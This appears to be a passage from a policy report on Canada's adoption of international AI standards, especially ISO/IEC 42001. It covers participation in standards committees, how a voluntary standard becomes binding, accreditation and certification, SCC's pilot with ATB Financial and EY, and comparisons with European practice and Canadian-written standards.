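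The paper identified two gaps in Canadian participation: a lack of consumer representatives and low membership from academia. It also raised concerns about small companies, which generally knew that they could take part and that the standards would affect them, but couldn't spare the staff. The institute suggested that the government fund a representative to attend meetings and speak for them, though it acknowledged that small companies' competing interests were a weakness in this idea.

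The institute recommended ways for researchers to contribute without holding a committee seat. One possibility was a tax credit for research spending tied to a proposal at a standards committee. The credit could bring in people who have useful results but little interest in years of meetings, although it might also encourage unnecessary proposals.

The recommendations on Indigenous participation raised a more basic disagreement. From the First Nations perspective the institute gathered, work on AI standards has limited value until governments address Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous governing bodies to control data about their communities, members, lands and resources. Rules for deploying an AI system can't repair harm that began when someone collected the training data without authority from those bodies. First Nations organizations also lacked the resources to follow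 so many committees. The institute did not obtain Inuit or Métis perspectives.

It also urged Canada to prioritize the standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, which became ISO/IEC 42005. Its project editor in 2024 was Peter Deussen of Germany.

Some of the institute's broader ideas did lead to action. Later in 2023, SCC launched the AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, the forum for which the institute had written the paper, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*. Anil Arora, then Canada's chief statistician, chaired it with two AI policy experts, Philip Dawson and Ashley Casovan. In May 2025, SCC and Statistics Canada opened an online hub to help organizations, particularly small businesses, find and understand standards. The hub resembles the institute's proposal for a Canadian version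 of the UK's AI Standards Hub. It makes standards easier to use, but it doesn't give small companies the funded representative that the institute suggested.

At the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union committed to strengthening an inclusive community for developing and applying AI standards. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), they also promised to deepen understanding of how standards affect human rights and to work with companies on building AI expertise. In Canada, SCC would do much of the work of broadening participation, because it selects the members of the mirror committees.

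SCC's ability to do this depends partly on federal money. The 2021 budget gave it $8.6 million for AI standardization over five years, ending in March 2026. On June 4, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new national AI strategy, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, noted that the strategy includes renewed funding for SCC's AI program. The commitment quoted by AI Governance Tracker includes helping to "shape global AI standards", but it does not give an amount or mention recruiting consumer or academic members.

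## What does adoption change for organizations in Canada?

Adoption gives an AI standard national status and a Canadian publisher, but it doesn't change the requirements or make them binding. The practical effect so far seems small. Canadian firms that seek certification for their AI management usually refer to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the CSA edition, and so does SCC when it accredits the certifiers.

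### How a standard becomes binding

A regulator can make a voluntary standard mandatory by citing it in a regulation. A government can also require it of companies that bid for public contracts, and a private buyer can write it into an agreement. For example, a bank could require its chatbot supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001, or to be certified to it, which would require passing an outside audit. The legal guide on Mondaq recommends using AI standards to set contract terms and to check a business partner before signing.

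The CSA and ISO/IEC editions of 42001 have the same requirements, so a contract can currently name either one to the same effect. That could change when ISO and IEC revise the standard. Unless it named a dated edition, a contract that referred to the latest CSA edition would keep the old requirements in force until CSA Group adopted the new text, which took 15 months last time.

No Canadian law or regulation appears to require compliance with 42001 in either edition. The most likely candidate to do so was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Management system standards could have supported it, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). The main laws promised in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence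 Strategy* (June 2026) concern privacy and online safety. Federal institutions must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

The closest thing to an official citation is in another voluntary standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025). Its preface names CSA ISO/IEC 42001:25 as a standard to align with. However, the list of documents that its requirements refer to omits 42001 and includes CAN-ASC-EN 301 549, an identical adoption of a European standard on accessible technology. An organization that claims to comply with CAN-ASC-6.2 must therefore meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549, but it does not have to follow 42001. If the government made CAN-ASC-6.2 mandatory, those clauses would become mandatory too, while 42001 would stay voluntary.

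### How certification works

An organization can follow 42001 without any outside check. If it wants independent confirmation, it hires a certification body, which audits its AI management system and issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements. An accreditation body assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. In Canada, SCC does this using ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.

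Organizations often seek accredited certification to standards such as ISO 9001 to qualify for procurement, comply with regulations or stand out from competitors, according to the *Management Systems* page of the Standards Council of Canada (SCC). SCC belongs to an international arrangement in which accreditation bodies recognize one another's work. The arrangement covers most of SCC's management system programs, so a company that needs its certificate accepted abroad should check that the AI program is included.

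Certification bodies can also operate without accreditation. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Sartoretto (2025) reported that Jose Costa of the certification body MHM Advisory warned about cheap, non-accredited offers. Costa's firm sells accredited certification, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Still, a buyer with a non-accredited certificate has no independent evidence that the auditor was competent.

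A certificate applies only to a defined scope, so a bank could certify the management of its fraud detection systems and leave out its hiring software.

### SCC's pilot

SCC tested this process in 2023, before ISO and IEC had published 42001. Ernst & Young (EY) Canada acted as the certification body, and ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, was the organization assessed. The third participant, the Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute), contributed its own scheme for assessing individual AI systems.

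The assessment against the draft standard had four steps:

1. ATB completed the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures taken against them.
2. EY turned the draft's requirements into specific controls and types of evidence, and compared them with ATB's existing practices.
3. ATB improved its practices and completed an assessment against the draft.
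4. ATB repeated the federal questionnaire, so that SCC could compare the scores.

ATB's score for risk mitigation went up, and ATB made the questionnaire mandatory. The Standards Council of Canada concluded that certification may be linked to a better ability to identify and reduce AI risks.

The evidence for that link is weak. The pilot covered one organization and had no comparison group. Companies also get credit on the questionnaire for the kinds of measures that 42001 calls for, so a company that adds them should score better whether or not its AI causes fewer problems. EY also helped ATB meet the requirements and then assessed it, while SCC acknowledged that in an ordinary audit the certification body would only assess. The lessons-learned report doesn't give the scores, and the detailed results are in a separate report available on request.

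In the second assessment, the RAI Institute applied its scheme to a system that suggests what ATB's staff should discuss next with a customer. As a result of the pilot, the institute removed or changed around five of the scheme's about 100 questions. Some requirements didn't apply because the system was low-risk and had little autonomy.

The biggest practical difficulty was establishing whether ATB had a complete list of its AI models. An auditor can check the models on a list, but showing that none are missing is much harder. In a medium-sized or large organization, staff outside the usual technical teams may build models or use open-source ones, and suppliers may add AI to ordinary business software.

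Some of the draft's controls also depended on vendors cooperating, and vendors might not agree to them. ATB was sometimes unsure whether it needed all the evidence listed. EY and ATB found words such as "organization" and "bias" unclear. The Canadian mirror committee passed this feedback on to SC 42, but 42001 does not reflect it. Participants had to join the mirror committee to read the draft, which delayed the project.

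The pilot also raised the question of how to judge an organization that manages older kinds of AI well but is less prepared for generative AI. SCC planned to address this in further guidance.

SCC used the pilot's results to revise its accreditation requirements, guidance and assessor training. According to Sartoretto, who works for SCC, it tightened its expectations for evidence and clarified what auditors need to know. The pilot also showed a need for AI inventories, records of data sources, and controls on third-party models. Another lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, so for higher-risk uses SCC now favours combining it with sector-specific rules that include testable criteria, as food safety certification programs already do.

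### Accredited certification today

By September 2025, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) had accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, MHM Advisory, and had other applicants. It accredited MHM using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 so that certification could begin sooner, then started moving the firm to the final version. There appears to be no Canadian edition of 42006, so SCC is using the international text directly.

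PwC Canada also offers certification to 42001. CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI* calls this "accreditation services", but PwC certifies organizations and doesn't accredit other certifiers. PwC's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* page describes the audits as accredited but doesn't name the accreditation body. PwC helps design management systems only for organizations it doesn't certify, so its auditors don't assess their own firm's advice. Accounting firms' professional codes of conduct can also restrict this kind of work, according to SCC's pilot.

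In August 2026, KPMG Canada announced its certification to 42001. Schellman Compliance issued the certification, and KPMG describes Schellman as accredited but doesn't name the accreditation body. Schellman is American, so its accreditor is most likely ANAB, the US accreditation body. ANAB opened its program for 42001 in January 2024, and at least 15 certification bodies have applied, according to ANSI. If ANAB accredited Schellman, KPMG's certification required neither an SCC-accredited auditor nor a Canadian edition of the standard.

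There is no sign that Canadian organizations are asking for certification to CSA ISO/IEC 42001 by name. KPMG's announcement refers to "ISO 42001" and its later account also uses "ISO/IEC 42001", but neither mentions the CSA edition. PwC and SCC also use the international number when they describe certification. The certificates themselves could be worded differently.

According to KPMG (2026), the firm first defined the scope of its management system, then compared its existing practices with the standard and strengthened its risk and impact assessments, monitoring and assignment of responsibilities. It advises other organizations to start with an inventory of their AI, which was also the hardest part of SCC's pilot, and to build on their existing privacy and security processes. KPMG sells this kind of preparation to clients, and its account leaves out what the work cost, how long it took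 and which operations the certificate covers.

In its 2026 strategy, the federal government promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. A 42001 certificate can't do this alone because it applies to an organization. The program would need criteria for products, closer to those in the RAI Institute's scheme in the pilot, and the strategy doesn't name a standard that would supply them.

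### The case for and against adoption

SCC supports adoption because it can make trade easier, keep Canadian standards in line with international ones and prevent duplication. A Canadian company that sells abroad would rather follow one set of requirements than several. In July 2024 the law firm Osler argued that the growing patchwork of AI laws, guidelines and codes made international standards more necessary.

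However, the company gets most of that benefit from the international text. A customer in Germany gains nothing from a CSA designation on the same requirements. Adoption helps with trade mainly by discouraging Canadian standards developers from writing a conflicting standard.

Many Canadian users seem content with the original international standards. The guide on Mondaq, written by lawyers at McMillan, cites SC 42's standards only by their international numbers, although it lists CAN-ASC-6.2 by its Canadian one. The lawyers may have seen no reason to cite a Canadian edition with the same content.

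Adoption is probably more useful to public bodies. It gives regulators a text that a Canadian committee has reviewed and a Canadian organization maintains, although regulations can also cite international standards directly. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, used the CSA designations for 42001 and for two ISO/IEC standards on accessible technology, which suggests that it prefers the national editions when they exist.

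There is little published criticism of CSA Group's AI adoptions in particular, but one general objection is that users have to pay for them. A small company that needs both 42001 and the separate standard on terminology has to pay for both. Accessibility Standards Canada publishes its standards free of charge, and the CIO Strategy Council, a Canadian non-profit, offered a data governance standard at no cost, according to Research Money's *New national standard for data governance published*. CSA Group has less freedom to do this because ISO and IEC own the copyright in the adopted texts.

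Another objection is that the Canadian edition comes out later than the international one. An organization can avoid the delay by buying the international edition, as KPMG and others could have done long before March 2025. But if the international edition works well enough during the wait, it is less clear why the organization would need the Canadian edition afterwards.

The adopted texts contain no Canadian requirements. The usual justification is that national changes would undo the benefits of a common standard. ISO/IEC 42001 does require each organization to consider its own circumstances and obligations, which would include Canadian privacy and human rights law. The standard can therefore be used anywhere, but a company has to work out for itself what Canadian law requires.

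### Comparison with Europe

European standards bodies have less choice about adoption than Canadian ones. In 2023, the European organizations CEN and CENELEC adopted the terminology standard as EN ISO/IEC 22989. Their members, the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, then had to give it national status. A member can adopt a standard on its own before CEN and CENELEC do, as Slovenia did with 42001. In Canada, an accredited developer decides on each standard separately, so CSA Group could adopt the guidance on evaluating AI quality without the quality model it relies on.

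Adopting a standard nationally doesn't make it mandatory in Canada or Europe, but the EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal role. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Canada has no general AI law that could give CSA Group's adoptions a similar role.

### A standard written in Canada

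Canadian standards developers can also write their own text, as they did with CAN/CIOSC 101. The CIO Strategy Council published that standard in 2019 after a year of work with more than 100 experts, according to Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019). It set minimum requirements for protecting human values and incorporating ethics in automated decision systems. IT World Canada described these requirements as auditable, so organizations in Canada had a standard they could check their conduct against four years before 42001 appeared.

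The standard is now in its second edition, CAN/DGSI 101:2025, which went to public review in July 2024, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Have Your Say on the Ethical Use of AI* (2024). It is for small and medium organizations, typically those with fewer than 500 employees, and covers generative AI. The Standards Council of Canada's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024) lists the federal directive on automated decisions among the rules and guidelines the standard helps organizations align with. CSA Group couldn't have added requirements for smaller organizations or a link to a Canadian directive in an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001.

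CAN-ASC-6.2 goes further than 42001, but only on accessibility. It requires organizations to enable people with disabilities to take part in every stage of an AI system's life, including design, procurement and monitoring. It also addresses harm to people who are far from the statistical average, which can persist even when the training data represents every group in proportion. An organization could identify the same problems through the impact assessment in 42001, but it would have much more freedom under that standard to decide what to do about them.

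However, a Canadian standard has less reach abroad and may not attract many users at home. CAN/DGSI 101 has an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations*, but the entry has no examples of the standard's use. Organizations submit these examples voluntarily, so some may be using the standard without reporting it.
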